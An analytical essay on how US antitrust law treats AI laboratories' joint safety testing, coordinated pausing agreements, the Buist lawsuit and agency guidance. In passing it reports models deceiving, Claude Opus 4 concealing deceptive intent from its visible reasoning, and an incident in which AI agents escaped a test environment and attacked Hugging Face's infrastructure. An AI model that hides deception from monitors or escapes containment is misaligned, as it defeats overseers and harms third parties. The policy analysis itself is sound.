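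The restriction greatly reduced the value of the results. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after the tests but before the reports were published, so Anthropic's findings concerned models that OpenAI was already replacing. GPT-5 presumably existed in some form in June. If Anthropic had tested it then, OpenAI could have fixed any flaws before releasing it.

### Plans for further tests

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a more formal arrangement. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*, citing a report by the technology news site The Information, describes a legally binding agreement that would give each company API access to the other's commercial models. Neither would keep data from the tests. On 22 September, Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, cautioned that the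 agreement was not final and that its details might change.

The reported terms are stricter than any the companies described in 2025 and would make the testing more dependable. They still cover only models on sale, so testing would not happen any earlier.

Google's role in joint testing is less clear. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) covers OpenAI's safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but that work may not include testing each other's models. The three companies also hope to set up a standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to people familiar with the plan cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That body could maintain a common set of tests.

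Researchers can compare rival companies' models without a mutual arrangement. In a study Anthropic describes, participants in its fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. Ordinary customer access is enough for this kind of study if the terms of service permit it. But a customer usually cannot get the safety filters relaxed, and cannot test a model before its release.

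Kumari reported in November 2026 that much safety testing still took place within the companies that develop the models (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*).

### Three arrangements and what each reveals

Laboratories that want outside scrutiny of their unreleased models can give each other access, run a common set of tests separately, or let an independent evaluator test all the models and report limited results. In each arrangement, revealing less to rivals means learning less from the tests.

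| Arrangement | Capability level revealed to rivals | Release timing revealed | Architecture revealed | Safety knowledge lost by closing the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange of access | Nearly all of it, since testers can ask the model anything | A model is almost ready | Clues from speed, input limits and visible reasoning | Early warning, if testers must wait for release; signs of deception, if they cannot see reasoning |
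| Shared tests, run separately | Scores, if the laboratories exchange them | The date of the scores | Very little | How rivals' models behave, if nobody exchanges scores |
| Independent evaluator | Whatever the limited result implies | Little, if results appear on fixed dates | Nothing, unless the evaluator leaks it | The details rivals need to find the same flaw in their own models |

Direct access reveals the most because a safety tester needs the same freedom to use the model as someone studying a competing product. To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, for example, the tester has to give it difficult programming tasks, and the results also show how well it would write ordinary software. Felstead notes in passing that access to a non-public model may let a competitor infer market-sensitive information, even if nobody mentions a launch date or a price.

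Hiding a model's reasoning keeps it from distillers, but a tester who sees only final answers will miss some of the best evidence about deception. In the 2025 exercise, for example, OpenAI's testers could read the reasoning that Claude Opus 4 produced before it answered. They found that Opus 4 often avoided openly deceptive language in its reasoning even when it went on to deceive, whereas o3 tended to state plainly that it planned to lie, which makes it easier to monitor. Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning.

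Shared tests avoid most of this exposure. Anthropic has published several of its tests for anyone to use, so a rival can run them without an agreement with Anthropic. A laboratory that runs the tests on its own models also avoids the problem of unfamiliar tools, because it knows how those models work best.

The weakness is that each laboratory then evaluates its own models, and its choice of settings can greatly affect the results. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to act as a maths tutor and resist students' attempts to get the full solution. OpenAI's models did better when their instructions came in a developer message, a feature that Claude lacks, and o3 then scored above 0.98 out of 1. OpenAI left the developer message out of the main comparison, but a laboratory testing alone could report only its best score.

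A fixed set of questions also gives an outsider no chance to follow up on something odd. According to Kumari, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A shared suite could include an automated tester like Anthropic's, which reacts to the model's answers, but the laboratory would still choose which conversations to report.

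An independent evaluator that doesn't sell a competing model can examine the unreleased model closely and tell other laboratories only whether it passed or failed. ICLE asks US agencies to protect data-sharing arrangements if an independent party runs them, the data are aggregated or anonymous, they exclude current prices, output and business plans, and other companies can join on equal terms. An evaluator could meet most of these conditions, but a test result is useful because it concerns a particular model, so it cannot be both informative and fully anonymous.

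Evaluators also have to be competent and independent. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside evaluators while there were still many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Dario Amodei proposed giving evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI promised to do the same. This access would help with the science but might make evaluators more reluctant to offend the company that hosts them.

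For unreleased models, the best choice seems to be for the rival to write the tests and for an outside evaluator to run them and send the full results only to the developer. The developer would benefit from the rival's ideas, while the rival would learn at most whether its tests had exposed a serious flaw. The rival could not follow up on odd answers itself, so the evaluator would need staff who could. OpenAI worked with an outside evaluator in a similar way in 2025, when it designed scheming tests with Apollo Research and then ran them on Claude.

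### Applying the rule of reason to a test before release

Suppose a laboratory plans to launch a model in eight weeks and gives a competitor's safety researchers two weeks of access to it. The companies sign a contract, which clearly counts as an agreement under Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

A court would then decide whether to presume the agreement harmful or weigh its effects under the rule of reason. In a 1985 appeals decision that Felstead quotes, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the rule of reason is the norm when companies combine their efforts productively. Joint testing fits that description well. A federal statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, also requires the rule of reason for contracts on many kinds of joint research and testing.

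Courts usually accept a contract restriction that is reasonably related to a legitimate joint project, as a federal appeals court did in *Aya Healthcare Services v. AMN Healthcare*, where two staffing companies worked together under a promise not to poach employees. If a competitor is testing a laboratory's model, the laboratory could probably promise to leave the tested version unchanged for two weeks, because testers need a stable model. If it promised not to launch the model until the competitor was satisfied, a court might well condemn that promise as an output restriction.

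Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The most likely complaint is that the competitor learned from the test, for example, that the new model was mediocre, and so dropped a planned price cut. A plaintiff would look for messages between the competitor's safety researchers and its product team, and for a change of plan soon after the test. The case would be much weaker if the researchers never spoke to the product team.

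It is unclear how much proof the plaintiff needs at this point. According to ICLE, American Airlines complained to the Supreme Court that appeals courts apply inconsistent standards, but the Court declined to hear the case.

If the competitor found that the model was far better than its own, it might instead rush its next launch and cut short its own testing. Faster competition would be unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but a test meant to improve safety would have made the industry less careful. Keeping the results away from product staff also protects against this.

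If the plaintiff shows harm, the laboratories have to show a benefit to competition, such as a more reliable product. They would need records of specific flaws that outside testers found and the developer's own staff had missed. The 2025 exercise would be of limited help. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings generally matched OpenAI's existing priorities, and a plaintiff could quote that as evidence that OpenAI would have found the problems anyway.

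The plaintiff can then argue that the laboratories could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way. An alliance between American Airlines and JetBlue failed partly for this reason. According to ICLE, the courts found that the alliance had reduced competition and the number of flights, that the airlines had no reliable evidence for the benefits they claimed, and that less restrictive means could have achieved those benefits.

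Direct testing of an unreleased model looks most vulnerable at this stage. A plaintiff could point to independent evaluators, and to Anthropic's own view that publishing test materials can scale better than direct coordination. The laboratories would have to explain why these alternatives were not good enough. They might say, for example, that the competitor's researchers had recently dealt with the same flaw and no evaluator yet knew how to look for it. This argument is much stronger for a short test of one specific danger than for open-ended access to the model.

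If no alternative would work, the court weighs the harm against the benefit. Felstead thinks such testing is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that courts would perhaps uphold most safety collaborations under the rule of reason. That seems right for a narrow test by researchers who keep the results to themselves. But ICLE describes such cases as expensive, slow and often unpredictable, so the laboratories might have to spend years in court to prove that their testing is lawful. Using an independent evaluator would put them in a stronger legal position at almost every step of the court's analysis.

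### Contract terms that matter

A well-written contract can limit what the tester learns and provide evidence of the companies' intent, though it cannot make an unlawful agreement lawful. The most important term is a ban on using the results to compete. It should cover the model's answers as well as the scores, because thousands of test conversations could also be used to train a rival product. The dispute over OpenAI's use of Claude shows that the companies take this risk seriously. A ban on using the results is easy to defend, but a promise not to build a similar product would itself restrict competition.

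Deleting the data, as reportedly envisaged in the 2026 talks, is the simplest way to enforce such a ban, but it makes the results harder to check. OpenAI discovered its grader's mistakes only by reviewing many answers by hand. If it had deleted the answers first, the results would have overstated how easily the Claude models could be jailbroken. Instead, the developer or an independent evaluator could keep the test records and let the tester consult them if someone disputed a finding.

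The contract should also specify who may see the results. The competitor can assign a clean team to the test and keep its members out of product decisions for some months afterwards. The companies could also run tests on fixed dates, perhaps every quarter, using whichever model the developer thinks most needs scrutiny. The competitor would then learn less about the launch date from the start of a test, although it might still infer the date from the model itself.

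Each company should keep the right to publish what it finds. In 2025, the companies exchanged results to avoid major misunderstandings, then published separately, and both reported some tests on which the other's models did better than their own. That is encouraging, though each knew that the other was about to report on its models. A developer needs time to correct errors, repair flaws and remove dangerous details, and it can reasonably ask the tester to wait until launch if the model is unreleased, but it should not be able to veto publication. If two laboratories could block each other's reports, both might withhold bad results, and their customers would lose a reason to choose the safer model.

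Waiting for launch would be dangerous if the tester found a flaw that could cause serious harm and the developer ignored it. The contract should therefore let the tester report such a flaw to a government body at any time. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, and the government body would have the information it needed to respond.

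## Agreements on the pace of development and the timing of releases

A laboratory that lets a rival test its model still decides when to release it. Under a pacing agreement, laboratories promise each other to slow, pause or time the development or release of their models, so each gives up part of that decision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly proposed coordination of this kind on 12 September 2026. Six days later, four customers sued Anthropic and three other companies, alleging that they had agreed to such coordination.

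### Why a promise differs from a warning

Suppose a laboratory learns that a common training method causes models to hide their mistakes, and it warns a rival that plans to launch in three weeks. The rival may postpone its launch, but if it finds a fix in four days, it can launch on time. If the two laboratories instead agree that neither will launch until both have fixed the problem, one that finds a fix in four days has to wait for the other, and neither gains much by hurrying. Customers might wait equally long in both cases, but the agreement removes the competitive pressure that could have shortened the wait.

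A court would judge the warning as an exchange of information, which is unlawful only if it leads the companies to compete less. The promise is itself an agreement to compete less, so it is an output restriction. In its advice to companies considering pacing agreements, the law firm Holland & Knight also counts limits on product quality and on the pace of production as output restrictions. A promise to improve models more slowly could therefore be unlawful even if no launch were delayed. The firm expects a court to take a quite different view of rivals that invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable.

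In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the country's large carmakers for allegedly agreeing to delay devices that reduce pollution, and the companies settled. AI laboratories that agreed to slow development would have nearly the opposite aim, because they want time to make their products safer, but they too would be deciding together how fast a product improves.

A laboratory may still announce that it is slowing down, and rivals may follow, if each decides for itself. Felstead writes that companies in a concentrated industry do not violate Section 1 merely by watching each other and acting alike, citing *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a Supreme Court case about telephone companies that stayed out of each other's territories.

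### Why safety does not excuse less competition

The leading case on output restrictions is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). Two universities challenged limits that the NCAA, the association that governs US college sport, had placed on how many American football games its members could sell to television. The Supreme Court explained that output limits ordinarily fall under the per se rule because they are so likely to harm competition. It nevertheless considered the NCAA's justification, because colleges cannot play football at all unless they agree on matters such as the size of the field and the number of players, but it still ruled against the NCAA under the rule of reason.

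Laboratories would struggle to claim the exception made for football, because a company can build and sell a frontier model without agreeing on anything with its rivals. They could more plausibly argue that a pause is too unfamiliar to courts for the per se rule to apply, since no US court seems to have ruled on an agreement to pause when a model fails a danger test.

If a court did hear the laboratories' justification, they would need an argument that the law recognises. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called the engineers' safety defence of their bidding ban "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress decided, by passing the Act, that competition generally produces better results, and judges may not reverse that decision for an industry that considers competition too dangerous. The usual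 case for a coordinated pause is that competition makes laboratories careless, which is very close to what the engineers argued.

In Washington, D.C., a group of lawyers who represented poor defendants jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held the refusal illegal per se in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), even though higher fees might well have given the defendants better representation. Holland & Knight concludes that a safety purpose is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classifies as a "naked" restraint, meaning one that serves no legitimate joint project.

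Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different. The harm could be catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought anything from a laboratory, so a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause with a defined trigger. But this seems to be a difference of degree, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer, and the Court did not make an exception for them.

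### Four ways to organise a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out the most detailed proposal in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, stops work on similar models and withholds related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same. The developers then investigate the capability, add precautions and resume work only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

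The scheme comes in four versions, which differ in what obliges a laboratory to pause.

| Version | What the laboratories commit to | Felstead's antitrust assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; each decides for itself, under public pressure | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with each other to commission outside tests, report failures and pause until models meet the thresholds | Considerable risk, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |
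| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor, with a duty to pause when any laboratory's model fails | Works much like a joint output restriction, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
| Legal requirement | Nothing beyond obeying the law | No violation |

The mutual auditor is the hardest version to assess. No laboratory signs anything with a rival, and the auditor applies fixed tests, so the laboratories cannot easily use a pause to protect each other's sales. Felstead thinks these features might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. He also wonders whether the auditor could qualify as a standard-setting body, since a federal statute requires the rule of reason for such bodies.

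Separate contracts are not a reliable defence, though. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose restrictions on other cinemas. There was no evidence that the distributors had agreed with each other. The Supreme Court still found a conspiracy, because each distributor joined the plan knowing that the others had received the same proposal. Laboratories that sign identical contracts with one auditor would be in a similar position, especially if each signs only because the others do.

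Felstead worries most that, under the auditor version, one company's failed test would stop another company's work. The auditor could drop that rule and require each laboratory to pause only when its own model fails. If every laboratory faces the same test, a competitor that catches up with the paused model will reach the same danger threshold and have to stop too. No laboratory could then pass that threshold without precautions, which is much of what a coordinated pause should achieve. However, competitors could keep working until they reached it, so the laboratory that paused first would lose some or all of its lead.

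In a June 2026 essay quoted by Felstead, Anthropic's research institute warned that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. It expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The institute also wanted any pause to have set terms for what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. These terms would make a pause more likely to hold, but as Felstead points out, they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what it requires. Laboratories could reduce their legal risk by keeping the arrangement vague, but then they would have less reason to trust each other.

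OpenAI makes a comparable promise in its charter, the company's statement of principles. It commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead thinks OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But the other company would presumably have to accept the assistance, and the charter mentions case-by-case agreements, so carrying out the promise might create an unlawful output restriction. The charter's conditions are so vague that this may never happen.

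### Amodei's proposal and the request for a waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued for slowing AI development but not halting it. Holland & Knight identifies two main reasons for this position. The first is that laboratories increasingly use AI to build more capable AI, and safety research is not keeping up. The second is that in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

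His plan has three steps:

1. Each laboratory admits independent evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, who have much the same access as employees and can report incidents as they happen. Amodei compared them to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks.
2. Laboratories in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to development.
3. Coordination extends to non-democratic governments, with international inspections to verify that everyone complies.

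Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whether or not other laboratories do, so this step needs no agreement between competitors. Most of the antitrust difficulty comes from coordination between laboratories. They might agree, for example, that once a model can break into software on its own at a certain rate of success, its developer must obtain specified safety certifications before developing or deploying it further. Amodei also suggested limits on the computing power used for training, the nature of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. A shared cap on computing power looks like the hardest of these to defend because it would restrict all models, including harmless ones, whereas a certification rule would apply only to models that had shown a dangerous ability.

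Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he mentioned mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions in a footnote. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he said more specifically that the government would not have to join the discussions between laboratories but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

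This request was much narrower than his plan. A waiver for conversations would let laboratories discuss a cap on computing power, but would not obviously let them adopt one. The broader exemption that Koenig reported on in October would cover the slowdown itself.

Mediation would not solve the problem on its own either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had jointly bought surplus gasoline to support prices argued that federal officials had known of and approved the programme. The Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain immunity and they had not followed that procedure. Laboratories that agree to delay their models are likewise still making an agreement, even if an official chairs the meeting.

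### How officials and rivals replied

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, responded at a Georgetown University event on 15 September. He did not name Anthropic and said he was giving his personal opinion. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He argued that regulation could keep newcomers out, while an exemption would let the established companies stop competing with each other. Koenig (2026), in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, took him to be questioning the companies' sincerity.

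Amodei had asked for both. In June he had called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Ferguson's objection is strongest against the two requests together. If a law set when every laboratory had to stop, the laboratories would not need permission to agree on it among themselves. Such a law could still burden newcomers, depending on how Congress wrote it.

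Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, took direct control of the Justice Department's antitrust division without formally announcing it or consulting the Senate, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. His offer in September to meet any laboratory with a concern did not commit the Department to any view on pacing. Kanter's view that the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work also leaves open whether an agreement to slow down is such work or an output restriction with a good motive.

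Other antitrust experts told reporters that existing law leaves enough room to cooperate against catastrophic risks. Several pointed to the agencies' earlier assurance that companies may share cybersecurity information. That assurance helps a laboratory that wants to warn a rival, but it has little relevance to a promise to delay development or a release.

On 14 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed federal safety requirements but wrote that the company need not wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said safety talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver. He and Amodei may have disagreed less than the headlines suggested, since Lehane was defending safety talks and Amodei also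 wanted limits on development.

Some smaller competitors objected to the proposal. According to The Indian Express, Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argued that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Two companies that agree on a danger threshold could set it at a level they can afford to meet but a smaller rival cannot. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, which made an antitrust exemption backed by the White House look unlikely.

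### The lawsuit against four laboratories

Customers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in California on 18 September. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They want treble damages and an injunction to stop the alleged conduct.

The plaintiffs say the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. According to their complaint, the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' responses as acceptance. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably on the day he published it. The plaintiffs also cite Lehane's remark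 that OpenAI was already working with two of its rivals, and a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for a service that competition would keep improving, so a joint slowdown makes the subscription worth less. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They also accept that each company may slow down on its own, and object only to the "shortcut" of collective restraint (The Korea Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). These concessions barely weaken their case, because under the engineers' precedent they can win even if everyone at the four companies was sincerely afraid.

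It is much less certain that the laboratories agreed to anything. The complaint cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. Praising an essay does not necessarily mean promising to act on it, and this essay set no launch date or limit on computing power that a rival could accept just by endorsing it. Under *Twombly*, a complaint must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not merely similar behaviour by companies with similar interests. The plaintiffs could cite the film distributors' case, in which the Supreme Court inferred an agreement from a proposal that each distributor knew the others had received. But those distributors then imposed specific restrictions, and the plaintiffs have yet to show that the laboratories did anything as definite. Lehane's remark may be their best evidence because it refers to actual joint work, though joint work on safety need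 not involve slowing development.

The July statement is weaker evidence because individual employees signed it and it asked the government to support a global slowdown. US law generally protects companies that jointly lobby for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs do not object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

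The plaintiffs will also have trouble proving their loss. They sued six days after the essay appeared, so it had little time to delay any product. OpenAI had paused some training and slowed other work that summer, but it did so after its own agents attacked Hugging Face. The plaintiffs would have to identify an improvement that arrived late because of the agreement and estimate what it was worth to a monthly subscriber.

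They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. The inference from the waiver request is weak, because a company may ask for a waiver before acting in order to stay within the law. But if courts accepted it, a cautious lawyer would advise against asking a regulator anything in public. An agency could reduce that risk by stating that it will not treat a request for guidance as evidence of wrongdoing, though private plaintiffs could still try to use it that way.

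The rulings reported so far have not resolved these points. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), published on 16 November, reported that the judge refused to separate the company. The ruling did not decide whether the four companies agreed to slow down. If the case survives an attempt to dismiss it, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages, which would show whether the companies had agreed to anything more definite than their public statements.

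### What antitrust experts advised

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, published antitrust experts' answers to a question about competing AI companies that agree safety requires them to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The question was whether the law should treat such an agreement as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. The Chamber offered two options, that existing principles suffice or that companies need an exemption or guidance.

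The Chamber reports that most respondents preferred guidance to an exemption, but it does not say how many people responded and quotes only seven answers, without names. The respondents' reasons are therefore more useful than the reported majority.

One expert objected to the claim that existing principles suffice. The claim implies that an agency or court may accept less competition in return for more safety. The engineers' case arguably forbids that trade-off, and agencies have no expertise in weighing it. If safety could justify a restriction, companies would soon propose other social goals as justifications. The expert preferred guidance to an exemption because an agency can more easily amend or withdraw guidance as the technology changes. But if the law does not allow safety to offset a loss of competition, guidance cannot change that, and a court could still find an agreement unlawful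 even if an agency had promised not to sue.

Another expert would leave antitrust law unchanged and regulate AI developers in advance, because the companies have shown that their own incentives do not protect the public. A third suggested that a standard-setting organisation could address safety within current law. Others wanted the Justice Department to respond promptly when companies request business review letters, which state whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One of these experts wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better". Only one quoted expert was open to an exemption, and that expert presented guidance as an alternative.

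### What guidance could cover and what needs a law

Guidance could cover forms of cooperation on pacing that leave each laboratory free to decide when to develop and release its models. These include admitting outside evaluators, using common tests, defining danger levels together and warning each other when a model reaches one. An agency could also confirm that it will not infer an agreement merely because several laboratories slow down after the same warning or publicly support the same safety proposal. Such guidance would not end a suit like *Buist*, but a judge might find the agency's view persuasive.

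An arrangement in which an auditor pauses only the laboratory whose model fails is a harder case, but guidance could still help. Felstead suggests that new guidelines explain when a pausing arrangement could come under the rule of reason. The agencies could look for an independent auditor, published tests that leave no room for discretion, and a pause that covers only the dangerous work and ends once the developer has fixed the problem. They could also require that newcomers be able to join on equal terms and that laboratories never discuss launch dates. A company could design an arrangement to meet these criteria, although it would still run some risk in court.

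Guidance is the wrong instrument for agreements to stop development whenever a rival's model fails, to cap computing power or to coordinate release dates. Laboratories would be agreeing to supply less, and antitrust law does not recognise safety as a defence. A company could still owe treble damages for conduct that the agencies had approved and the government had encouraged.

Congress could pass an exemption for such agreements or require developers to stop at a defined threshold. A requirement seems better because it would bind laboratories that refuse to join a voluntary pause, and a public body would set the threshold instead of companies with a financial interest in it. If the requirement applied only to models with dangerous capabilities, it could also address part of Ferguson's concern about newcomers, since small companies whose models never reach the threshold would have little to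 do to comply. Felstead considers a statutory duty the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

Congress could also give a regulator the power to order a pause, which would suit emergencies better than a fixed threshold. If outside testers reported a serious flaw shared by several models, the regulator could order each affected developer to stop, without the developers having to discuss their launches with each other. The order would have to be binding, because after *Socony-Vacuum* an official's request would give little protection to companies that agreed among themselves to comply. A US order would reach only companies under US jurisdiction, so a pause that included Chinese laboratories would still need an agreement between governments.

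## The forms of United States antitrust guidance and the protection each gives

US antitrust agencies give guidance on cooperation between competitors in three main forms: general guidelines for every industry, policy statements on a single subject, and letters about a single plan. As of early December 2026, none of these suits AI safety well, because the agencies withdrew their general guidelines in 2024, the most relevant policy statement is about cybersecurity, and a letter usually takes months. Two statutes offer stronger protection, but each covers only part of what laboratories want to do together.

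### The guidelines of 2000

For 24 years, a company planning to work with a competitor could consult the FTC and Justice Department's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) without applying for anything. Its lawyers compared the plan with the guidelines and estimated how likely the agencies were to challenge it. The agencies offered no firmer assurance and kept their discretion to judge each case on its facts.

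The agencies first looked at the type of agreement. They treated types that almost always raise prices or reduce output as illegal per se, unless the companies were genuinely combining their work and reasonably needed the restriction to do so. They examined all other agreements under the rule of reason. If an agreement's purpose and nature raised concerns, they looked at market shares, how free the participants remained to compete, and how likely newcomers were to enter the market. They considered benefits only after finding likely harm.

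The guidelines included a worked example that closely resembles a pacing agreement. Three companies can each make a torch battery that lasts a hundred years, but they expect to earn less in total if they all sell it. They agree to use only copper parts, and because the new battery needs a zinc part, none of them can launch it. The agencies would probably have challenged this agreement as illegal per se. Laboratories that delay a dangerous model have a better motive, but they too could be using a shared technical rule to keep a product off the market. The agencies also did not count benefits that depend on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable, which was the engineers' argument in 1978.

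Another example is more encouraging for laboratories that share warnings. Two software companies sell through a joint marketing firm, which sends them quarterly reports on customers' comments. Each company learns what customers think of its own product and of such software in general, but not of the other company's product. The agencies would not have investigated further, partly because both companies had small market shares. The Frontier Model Forum could sort warnings in the same way, reporting a flaw in one model only to its developer and a flaw common to many models to everyone. But the Forum's members include some of the largest AI companies, so the example would have reassured them less.

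The agencies also described two safety zones, which covered conduct they would not challenge "absent extraordinary circumstances". The general zone applied if the participants and their joint project together held no more than 20% of each affected market. Two companies with 6% each and a joint project with 3% would have qualified with a total of 15%, but adding a third company with 6% would have raised the total to 21%, above the limit. The leading laboratories would almost certainly exceed 20% of any market for frontier models, so they would have needed the other safety zone, which was for research.

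### How the research test would apply to AI laboratories

Under the research zone, the agencies would ordinarily not challenge a joint research project over its effect on innovation if at least three independently controlled research efforts outside the project had the specialised assets and the incentive to do closely similar work. To judge whether the work was similar enough, the agencies considered its nature, scope, size and timing. They also considered the developer's access to money, skilled staff and intellectual property, and the developer's ability to turn the results into products.

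Suppose the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) start a joint programme to develop training methods that make models easier to control. None of them counts as an outsider, because all six are in the project. SpaceXAI is the obvious first outsider, and the result then depends on who else counts as one.

| Outside developers whose research is similar enough | Number | Result |
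|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI only | 1 | Outside the safety zone |
| SpaceXAI and two Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI | 3 | Inside |
| SpaceXAI and two smaller Western developers, such as Cohere and Mistral | 3 | Inside |

The Chinese developers have skilled researchers and capable models. But US export controls limit their access to advanced chips, and some American customers will not buy from them, so an agency could doubt the size of their research and their ability to sell the results. Counting Moonshot AI would also be awkward for the members, because OpenAI accuses people associated with the company of copying its models' reasoning, and a developer that relies on copying is not an obvious substitute for one that does original research. Cohere and Mistral raise less doubt about independence, but an agency could question their scale, because a small developer may be unable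 to test a training method on the largest models.

A project between OpenAI and Anthropic alone looks easier because it leaves three outsiders, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, but Google has invested in Anthropic. *The “Safety” Cartel*, an aicentral newsletter article about these companies' ties, also puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27% and notes that Amazon holds a stake in Anthropic. A minority stake does not necessarily give the investor control, but it gives an agency a reason to ask whether the investor's research is independent.

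The count also depends on what the project aims to develop. If it is a test for dangerous behaviour, universities and independent evaluators such as METR may be able to do similar work, so the members could find three outsiders without counting rival developers. But if the test requires access to the inner workings of an unreleased frontier model, most of those candidates would no longer count.

A safety zone is supposed to spare companies a detailed inquiry, but the laboratories would have needed one to find out whether they were inside the zone. Falling outside it did not make a project unlawful, and the agencies stressed that many such projects were good for competition. Both zones excluded agreements that were illegal per se, so if the agencies considered a joint pause to be one, it would have been excluded however many companies stayed out of it.

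### Withdrawal without a replacement

On 11 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the agencies withdrew the guidelines. Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reported that the FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw them. Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman, voted against withdrawal.

The agencies explained their decision in *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors*. Courts had decided many important cases since the guidelines were issued, and the guidelines relied on other policy statements that were no longer in force. The guidelines also did not address newer technologies, including AI and algorithmic pricing. The agencies feared that the guidelines might create "safe harbors that have no basis in federal antitrust statutes".

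The complaint about safe harbours is the least convincing. Agencies cannot create exemptions, but they constantly decide which cases not to bring, and describing those cases in advance does not change the law. The guidelines' age was a reason to revise them. Instead, the agencies advised businesses to read the statutes and court decisions. They conceded that parts of the guidelines might still describe the law accurately, but did not say which.

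The Sherman Act and the court decisions stayed the same, so a lawyer can still use the guidelines as a summary of the law as it stood in 2000, but she can no longer tell a client that the agencies follow them.

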